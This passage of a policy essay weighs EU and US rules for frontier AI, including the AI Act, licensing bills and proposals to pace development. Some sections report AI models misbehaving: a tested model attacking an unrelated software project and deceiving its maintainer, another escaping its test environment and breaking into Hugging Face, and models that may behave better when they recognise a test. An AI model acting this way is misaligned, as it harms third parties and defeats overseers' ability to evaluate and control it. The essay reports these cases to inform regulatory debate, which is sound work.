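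The Commission could make a company switch off a chatbot in Europe within days, but the Act's main veto over frontier models would usually come too late for a model with open weights.

### Precaution in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company identifies the risks that its model might pose, writes scenarios for each, tests the model and estimates the danger. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

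The company must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Officials should therefore have at least a week to read it before the release, but the Code gives them no power to reject it.

Companies that sign the Code recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". In practice, they agree to consider how quickly AI is improving and spreading when they list a model's risks. This fits the Commission's general view of precaution, which weighs costs against benefits. The Code also calls for measures in proportion to the risk, and encourages developers to find ways to guard against biological weapons without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine.

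One sentence comes closer to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Under it, developers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. This puts the burden of proof on developers only when they want to use less advanced methods. They do not have to prove that a model is harmless before releasing it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta.

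### Whose rules these are

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission took most of the Act's procedures from EU product law, under which a manufacturer shows that a toy or a lift meets safety requirements and then puts a CE mark on it. It extended this system to decisions about people's lives because it was worried about discrimination and privacy. The Commission's overview still justifies the Act mainly with examples such as an applicant who cannot find out whether an AI system unfairly rejected them for a job or a public benefit.

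One argument for advance rules does not depend on the risk of catastrophe. Many victims of biased software are invisible, just as critics point out that the victims of delay are. A rejected applicant who never learns why is unlikely to sue, so a law that relies on complaints will miss most of the harm. But an employer can correct a bad hiring system and a bank can reconsider a loan, so the argument from irreversible loss gives little support to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Supporters of those rules therefore need to show that the paperwork reduces discrimination.

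The European Parliament and national governments added the systemic-risk duties later, when they amended the proposal. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had been urging lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems since 2021. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The compromise kept the duties but let companies meet them through the Code. Bengio led one of the groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another. The chapter singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

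Critics can fairly hold AI safety advocates responsible for the Act's systemic-risk duties, but these apply to few companies and let each developer judge its own model. Critics can't fairly hold advocates in general responsible for the rules on hiring, exams and lifts, though advocates who praised the whole Act share a little of the blame for the rest of it.

The people who drafted the safety chapter also tried to keep it narrow. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. This supports the critics' point that rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, although in this case the drafters themselves asked for the change. They also wanted the AI Office's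 safety unit to grow to 100 people, because an office with too few experts would struggle to judge what the companies sent it.

### Draghi and the estimates of cost

The Act's most influential critic is Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on Europe's economy for the Commission in September 2024. He listed the AI Act among EU laws that take a precautionary approach, "dictating specific business practices ex ante to avert potential risks ex post". His example was the computing threshold for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most influenced by AI safety. He did not measure the Act's effects, and he also blamed Europe's slow growth on a fragmented market, expensive energy and a shortage of investment in young companies.

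A year later Draghi turned to the next stage, the high-risk rules, which he wanted the EU to pause until it better understood their drawbacks. He said that the bans had caused no major complications and that the Code had clarified developers' responsibilities. His most concrete demand therefore concerned rules that AI safety advocates had done little to shape.

Estimates of the cost of the high-risk rules vary widely. In 2021 the Commission expected a developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a higher range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems and attributes it to the Commission.

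The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, which receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and a small firm up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that helped prepare the Commission's estimate, replied that the Center had reached the €31 billion figure by treating far too many AI systems as high-risk and assuming that companies had none of the required procedures in place.

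Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the requirement for a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. A medical device company already has one, but a start-up that sells hiring software may have to build one from scratch. Each estimate also suited the body that produced it, since the Commission was defending its proposal and the Center for Data Innovation opposed it. All the estimates are forecasts, because the main high-risk rules have never applied.

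### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products arrived late in the EU or not at all, and critics often blame the AI Act. The companies mostly gave other reasons:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a launch in 180 other countries and territories | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch | GDPR |
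| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images | Meta withheld the licence from people and companies based in the EU in 2024 | GDPR |

The Digital Markets Act makes the largest technology companies open their products to competitors. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to keep ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks. This is the clearest case so far of a European official blocking a chatbot.

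The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so they cannot have applied to any of these products. Fear of future rules may have played some part. When Meta withheld its image models, it complained of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", a phrase that covers more than one law. But Meta and Apple were fighting European regulators at the time, and had a reason to make the rules look as bad as possible to European voters.

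The table supports a broader version of the critics' charge, that European technology law as a whole delays useful products, but it provides little evidence about the burden of AI safety rules. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, and four months is too short a period to judge them by.

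### What the GDPR did to apps

The best measurement of the harm a broad European technology law can do also concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

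The apps that disappeared were a smaller loss than the figure suggests, since most apps in the store had few users. The fall in new apps mattered more because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, halving the number of new apps halves the number of hits, which is the same kind of loss as Peltzman's missing drugs.

Janssen and colleagues then built a model of the market in which developers launch apps if they expect to cover their costs, and users choose among those available. They compared the market's long-run state with and without the GDPR, and found that the law reduced both app use and the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

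These results are less certain than the counts of apps. The GDPR applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was based, so the study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may have discouraged some developers. The estimate of the long-run loss depends on the model's assumptions about how people choose apps and how developers respond to lower profits.

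The study does not estimate the benefits of privacy. Janssen and colleagues infer an app's value from how much people use it, but someone who uses a free torch app may not know that it sells their location. If some of the missing apps made money that way, their disappearance was partly what the law was meant to achieve. They acknowledge that the GDPR may have had privacy benefits, and conclude only that the loss of innovation was substantial. Judging the law overall would also require an estimate of what the extra privacy was worth.

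The finding is a reason to worry about the high-risk rules, because compliance costs could deter small companies that sell hiring or credit software, much as the GDPR deterred app developers. It applies much less to the systemic-risk duties, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model will not give up over having to write a safety framework. Those duties could still become a serious burden if the threshold stays the same and comes to cover much smaller developers.

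### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a wider package to simplify digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only when the standards were ready, or by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

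The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. It moved the start for hiring, credit and other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also makes several rules easier to follow:

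- Industrial machinery will follow its own safety law, which will take in equivalent AI requirements.
- AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component.
- Every small or medium-sized company may now use a simpler quality management system. Previously only the very smallest could.

The last change targets the largest item in the cost estimates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not change the duties on general-purpose models. Lawmakers thus delayed the parts of the Act that came from product safety and civil rights, but not the part that came from AI safety.

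Critics can say that the postponement proves the rules were premature. The EU set a date for detailed requirements before anyone had written the standards that would explain how to meet them. In the amending law, the EU acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This supports Dickinson's argument that legislators lack the knowledge to write good detailed rules. The standards were probably missing because engineers had no settled way to measure qualities such as fairness or adequate human oversight.

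The other reading is that the EU, accused of being unable to change its rules, did so in just over eight months and by a large majority. American regulators took about 50 years to reconsider their principle on radiation exposure. But the EU's task was unusually easy because the rules had not yet taken effect, so no company had built its products around them and no official had spent a career enforcing them.

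The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not reduce those requirements. This criticism is a little harsh, given the relief for machinery and small companies, but most of the original requirements remain. Because the dates are fixed, the same problem could return in December 2027 if the other standards are late again.

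Delay harms the people the rules were meant to protect, and some of that harm will outlast the new deadline. A company that sells a high-risk system before the rules start can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to put hiring and credit software on the market under the exemption. The exemption also gives them a reason to leave an old system alone, since a major improvement would bring it under the full requirements.

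## Proposals for government approval before release in the United States

The vetocracy charge fits best where a law would bar a company from releasing an AI model until an official approves it. California and New York dropped their bans on risky releases, and the EU lets frontier developers judge their own models. A US senator proposed a true licensing law in December 2026. By then the Trump administration had held back two leading companies' models, while insisting that it did not require licences.

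### How the idea began

The best-known early case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung and co-written by Korinek and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. The paper argues that frontier models are hard to regulate after release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and others can copy or reproduce a model.

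The paper proposed that governments set safety standards and make developers register and report. To enforce the standards, it considered letting a supervisory authority penalise developers who broke them, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to train one. Altman had already told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes OpenAI's support for licensing as part of a political moment that soon passed.

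The participants in Toner's workshops judged licensing infeasible that August. They had good reason, because the government had no agreed test for whether a model was dangerous and few people who could have run one.

Two later Senate bills would have required government review of AI models before release, but neither became law. The first, from 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to check models for national security risks and banned the release of risky ones, according to the entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The second, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing, with steep daily fines for those who refused, according to Biometric Update's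 *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The evidence that changed minds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public, because it was so much better than earlier models at breaking into software. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own systems. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, and the company alone chose who could use the model.

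The announcement changed the debate in Washington. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws, but that their statements and actions then shifted remarkably.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. If rivals were likely to catch up in about seven months, the restriction could give defenders a head start but no lasting protection. The restriction's drawbacks were fairly small, because Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

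In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

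One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

In October METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

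Whether METR's review would justify blocking Anthropic's models depends on who bears the burden of proof. The review would not help a regulator that had to show the models were dangerous, but it would be a reason to refuse approval if Anthropic had to prove them safe, even though METR thought the risk was probably low. A strict licensing office could therefore have blocked models that its best advisers believed were safe enough.

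These events make it hard to dismiss unmanaged risk, the expected harm from a technology released without adequate precautions. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval before release. Both break-ins happened during tests, so a rule about release would not have prevented either, though a rule about test security might have. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview without being ordered to. The better argument for a legal power over releases concerns later models. Limited capability is poor long-term protection when companies are working to make models more capable, and another company might not choose to hold its model back.

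### Licensing without a licensing law

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and, under its terms, did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Fable had been on sale for three days. The public has since regained access to Fable models.

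OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead offered the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

During those 12 days, while OpenAI was waiting for the government's permission, the Financial Times published an interview with Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", and said this would never happen under Trump. This was his prediction, and the administration never issued it as formal policy.

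Officials finalised their testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. By December the leading developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

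The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, calls this licensing in everything but name. OpenAI's statements support much of the Center's account. The delay to GPT-5.6 was short and the administration could decide quickly, so this was hardly a vetocracy in Fukuyama's sense. But companies and the public did not know what standard a model had to meet, and no published rule limited how long officials could take.

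A company also had little chance to appeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a business can usually ask a federal court to overturn an agency's refusal, or to order a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed, but Congress exempted export controls from most of that law. An ordinary licensing statute could therefore give developers more protection than they had in June, even though it would create a permanent veto.

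### The three bills of December 2026

Members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. The main differences are these:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
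|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Condition for release | Government approval | The model must meet federal safety standards | No binding federal standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |

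Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one with a full licensing system. If an official did nothing, the model would stay off the market unless the law made approval automatic after a deadline. The developer would bear the burden of proof and the consequences of any delay. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

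Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company may release a model unless the government intervenes. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers how they decide on releases, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could face criminal charges and a civil penalty of up to $10 million. The bill's top tier began at $5 billion in annual revenue, and $10 million is only 0.2 percent of that, so the criminal charges would be the main deterrent.

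The SAFE AI Act comes between the two on release, but in other ways it would give the government the most power. Its evaluators would test models before release and also before internal use, which drug-style approval does not cover. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Once testing was finished, a company could probably release a model that met the standards unless the Secretary acted to stop it. A slow evaluator could still delay a release by not finishing the tests.

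*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", and says the emergency power to halt models is for those that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that this power would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the government could start halting models almost immediately, but most of the rules meant to guide it would not apply until about mid-2028. Supporters worry that this is too long to wait for safety rules. Companies would also have the least idea during this period of what might get their models stopped.

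None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. But the idea has support beyond these sponsors. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

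Critics are right that leading AI safety groups want someone in government to be able to block a model's release. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asked for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute also signed. The letter did not explicitly ask for licences, but ARI had complained that the FRONTIER Act left the decision to release a seriously threatening model "in the hands of the developers".

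### Nobody has a reliable safety test

A regulator can only make good decisions if its tests separate dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of those but also wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. If the regulator follows the test, the results are:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16 | 98 |
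| Approved | 4 | 882 |

The regulator prevents most of the dangerous releases, but about six out of seven refusals are mistakes. The refusals are still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as refusing a safe one. A model that could help start a pandemic easily meets that condition, but one whose worst likely result is embarrassing chatbot answers does not. The condition is easier to meet if the developer can fix a refused model and apply again.

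The results get much worse if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well. If such models passed as often as safe ones, the regulator would stop only two of them and would wrongly refuse 49 safe models for each one it stopped. The other 18 would go on sale with official approval, which might make customers less careful. There is some reason to fear that models will recognise tests and behave differently. When the UK institute replayed its July incident with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may be real or may partly reflect awareness of the test.

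Tests of a model's abilities are more reliable than tests of how it will behave. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, evaluators know it has the skill. If it fails, they may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have held back. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident when a test reveals a dangerous ability, but much less confident when it reveals none. This favours rules that restrict models with proven dangerous abilities over rules that require proof of safety.

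Defenders of licensing can correctly reply that companies face the same uncertainty and release models anyway. A company's own tests also have the drawback that it profits from passing them. But an official who knows no more than the company won't necessarily make better decisions. Approval helps most if it comes with evidence that the company lacks or would prefer not to collect.

### Incumbents and newcomers

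Licensing also tends to favour established companies. A large developer can keep selling its old model while officials review the new one, but a start-up waiting for approval of its first model has nothing to sell, and its investors may not wait long. Developers that release their models' weights face a further problem, because a cautious regulator might refuse any model that nobody can withdraw later.

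Exemptions for small companies can reduce this problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue, a tenth of the threshold for the main duties in California's law. It put heavier duties on those above $5 billion. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company could build or modify a very capable model. An American approval requirement would also have limited reach over foreign developers. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models. An American regulator could keep such a company's product out of the American market, but it could not stop the company from publishing the weights abroad.

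The recent lobbying does not show incumbents asking for licences to keep out rivals. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, but in October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, a powerful company is still trying to write its own rules, but the danger would be that those rules are too weak to protect the public. Critics of precaution rarely mention that danger when they warn of regulatory capture.

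### A regulator who answers to the president

Cochrane predicted that an office with power to approve chatbots would censor them. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, has much the same fear. It points to the administration's legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models and to an executive order against "woke AI". It imagines officials secretly demanding changes to what a model may say as a condition of release, or a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee.

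These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a rule has to work under presidents its supporters distrust. The power to approve releases is especially tempting to abuse when one office holds it, because a few weeks' delay can be worth a great deal to a company's competitors, and an official can always find a plausible safety reason for the delay.

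The Center for American Progress still wants Congress to let the government impose temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Each of these safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would also give more people a say, so some would bring back the delays that critics dislike. The best compromise is probably a short restriction that expires unless the government persuades a judge to extend it. The government could then act on the day it discovered a danger, but would soon have to defend its evidence.

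### Four ways to avoid a vetocracy

#### Preparing without deciding

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid choosing between licensing and inaction for now. Governments should instead build the expertise, information and testing facilities they would need to regulate, and leave detailed restrictions until there is better evidence for them. This is a good answer to the lack of reliable tests, because a government that wants better tests has to pay people to develop them. It also puts little burden on small developers and creates few vetoes.

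Preparing the option will not help much if Congress waits for proof of danger and then takes two years to pass a law. Letting an agency act sooner solves that problem but brings back the risk of political abuse. Another risk is that a government gives up its existing rules while it prepares for better ones, which leaves it with fewer options. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he believed it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

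#### Voluntary private certification

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, proposed a private alternative in a 2025 paper on the governance of frontier AI. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them, and it could revoke the licence of a careless certifier. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models.

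Nobody could veto a release under this plan, and a president would find it harder to control several private bodies than one public office. Certifiers could also revise their standards faster than Congress can revise a law, an argument supporters also make for the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

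But competition might reward the most lenient certifier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a policy blueprint that also relied on private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent. With five customers of equal size, a certifier that drove one away would lose a fifth of its income. The plan also does least about reckless companies, which worry people most, because they can decline to take part. And it protects certified companies from some of the lawsuits that would otherwise give them a reason to be careful. An established company with good lawyers would probably get that protection more easily than a newcomer.

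#### Approval by default after a deadline

A third design keeps the veto but sets a deadline for using it. If the regulator does not object within, say, 60 days, the company may release its model. American drug law worked this way from 1938 to 1962, and Kelsey was still able to block thalidomide.

A deadline prevents the most damaging kind of delay, which is delay that nobody has to justify. It also makes political abuse slightly harder, because an official who wants to block a model has to refuse openly instead of doing nothing. The main weakness, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, is that the rule restrains developers only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose five laboratories each release six models a year, and a thorough review occupies one team for six weeks. The agency would need about three and a half teams working all year. With two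 teams, it could review about 17 of the 30 models, and the other 13 would be released without review.

Hostile politicians could therefore disable the system by cutting its budget. A frightened agency could cause the opposite failure by refusing every model it had no time to study. Congress could limit both problems by funding the reviews with fees from developers, as it did for drug reviews in 1992, and by requiring written reasons for each refusal.

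#### Rules triggered by measured capabilities

The last design requires approval only for models that pass a specified danger threshold, so companies could release most models without it. If tests showed that a model could, for example, guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus, the company would need approval or have to meet much stricter conditions. Several developers' own safety policies already work in a similar way.

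Requiring approval only for models that tests show to be dangerous fits the evidence better than general licensing. It uses the more reliable kind of test and exempts the ordinary products for which delay brings little benefit. It is also fairer to newcomers than a threshold based on money, because a start-up would need approval only if its model was dangerous. Politicians would have less room for abuse if the law set the danger threshold in advance, but they could still pressure whoever ran the tests.

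The capability threshold for requiring approval is hard to set. Mythos Preview seemed to offer a large gain in exploiting software flaws and an uncertain one in finding them, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should have needed approval. A threshold that is too low will make useful security tools wait for a licence. If it is too high, or if a model hides its abilities, the first clear sign of danger may be an attack. Testing also has to take place before training is finished, because thieves can steal a model even if its developer never releases it.

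METR reviewed models whose limited capability was the main reason to think the risk was low. A capability trigger would apply just when that reason no longer held, and the company would then have to rely on its safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves. METR found that evidence far from adequate. A regulator who received the same kind of report for a much more capable model would have to refuse approval or take a serious risk. The trigger could spare most models from a veto, but the hardest decisions would still depend on unfinished safety research.

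## Proposals to slow frontier development, and models of what delay costs

A developer that needs a licence to release a model can usually still use that model to build the next one, so some people want rules on how fast companies make AI more capable, which they call pacing. The purpose of pacing is delay, so it fits the critics' description of AI safety better than anything else advocates have proposed.

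### Amodei's essays and a six-week delay

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Dean Ball, one of the signers, said he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

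Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

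He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He writes that studying the dangers of advanced AI on 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn much more from them, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

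His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies backed the call within two days.

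On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast developers could use AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

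In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

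The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

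Some people doubt Anthropic's motives. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Scientific American reported similar doubts about an earlier call for a pause, which came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. Outsiders can't settle this from a blog post, though evaluators inside the company probably could. Either way, nobody outside Anthropic could veto the training run, and a delay of two or three days can't have harmed the public much. The extra time can't have added much safety either, so the delay's main value may lie in the security work and in the example it sets.

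### Four ways to set the pace

In August the AI Futures Project had published a menu of rules that the US government could impose. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That none of it improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its computing |
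| Older models for research | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe | The risk itself, as independent assessors judge it |

Unlike a licence, the rules on computing power don't require approval for each project, which matters for the vetocracy charge. Under a minimum-share rule, a company can train whatever it likes with the computing power it has left, and no official examines the project or gives a neighbour or rival a hearing. Lifland and colleagues add that such a rule applies equally to every frontier company, so a government would struggle to use it against one it disliked. However, the rule slows harmless research as much as dangerous research.

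A cap on risk is better targeted because it would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a misaligned model, and would let fast work continue when the evidence for safety was good. But it depends on assessors who can quantify the chance of catastrophe, and a hostile government could pressure them. Lifland and colleagues also concede that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. The American aviation regulator allows at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse.

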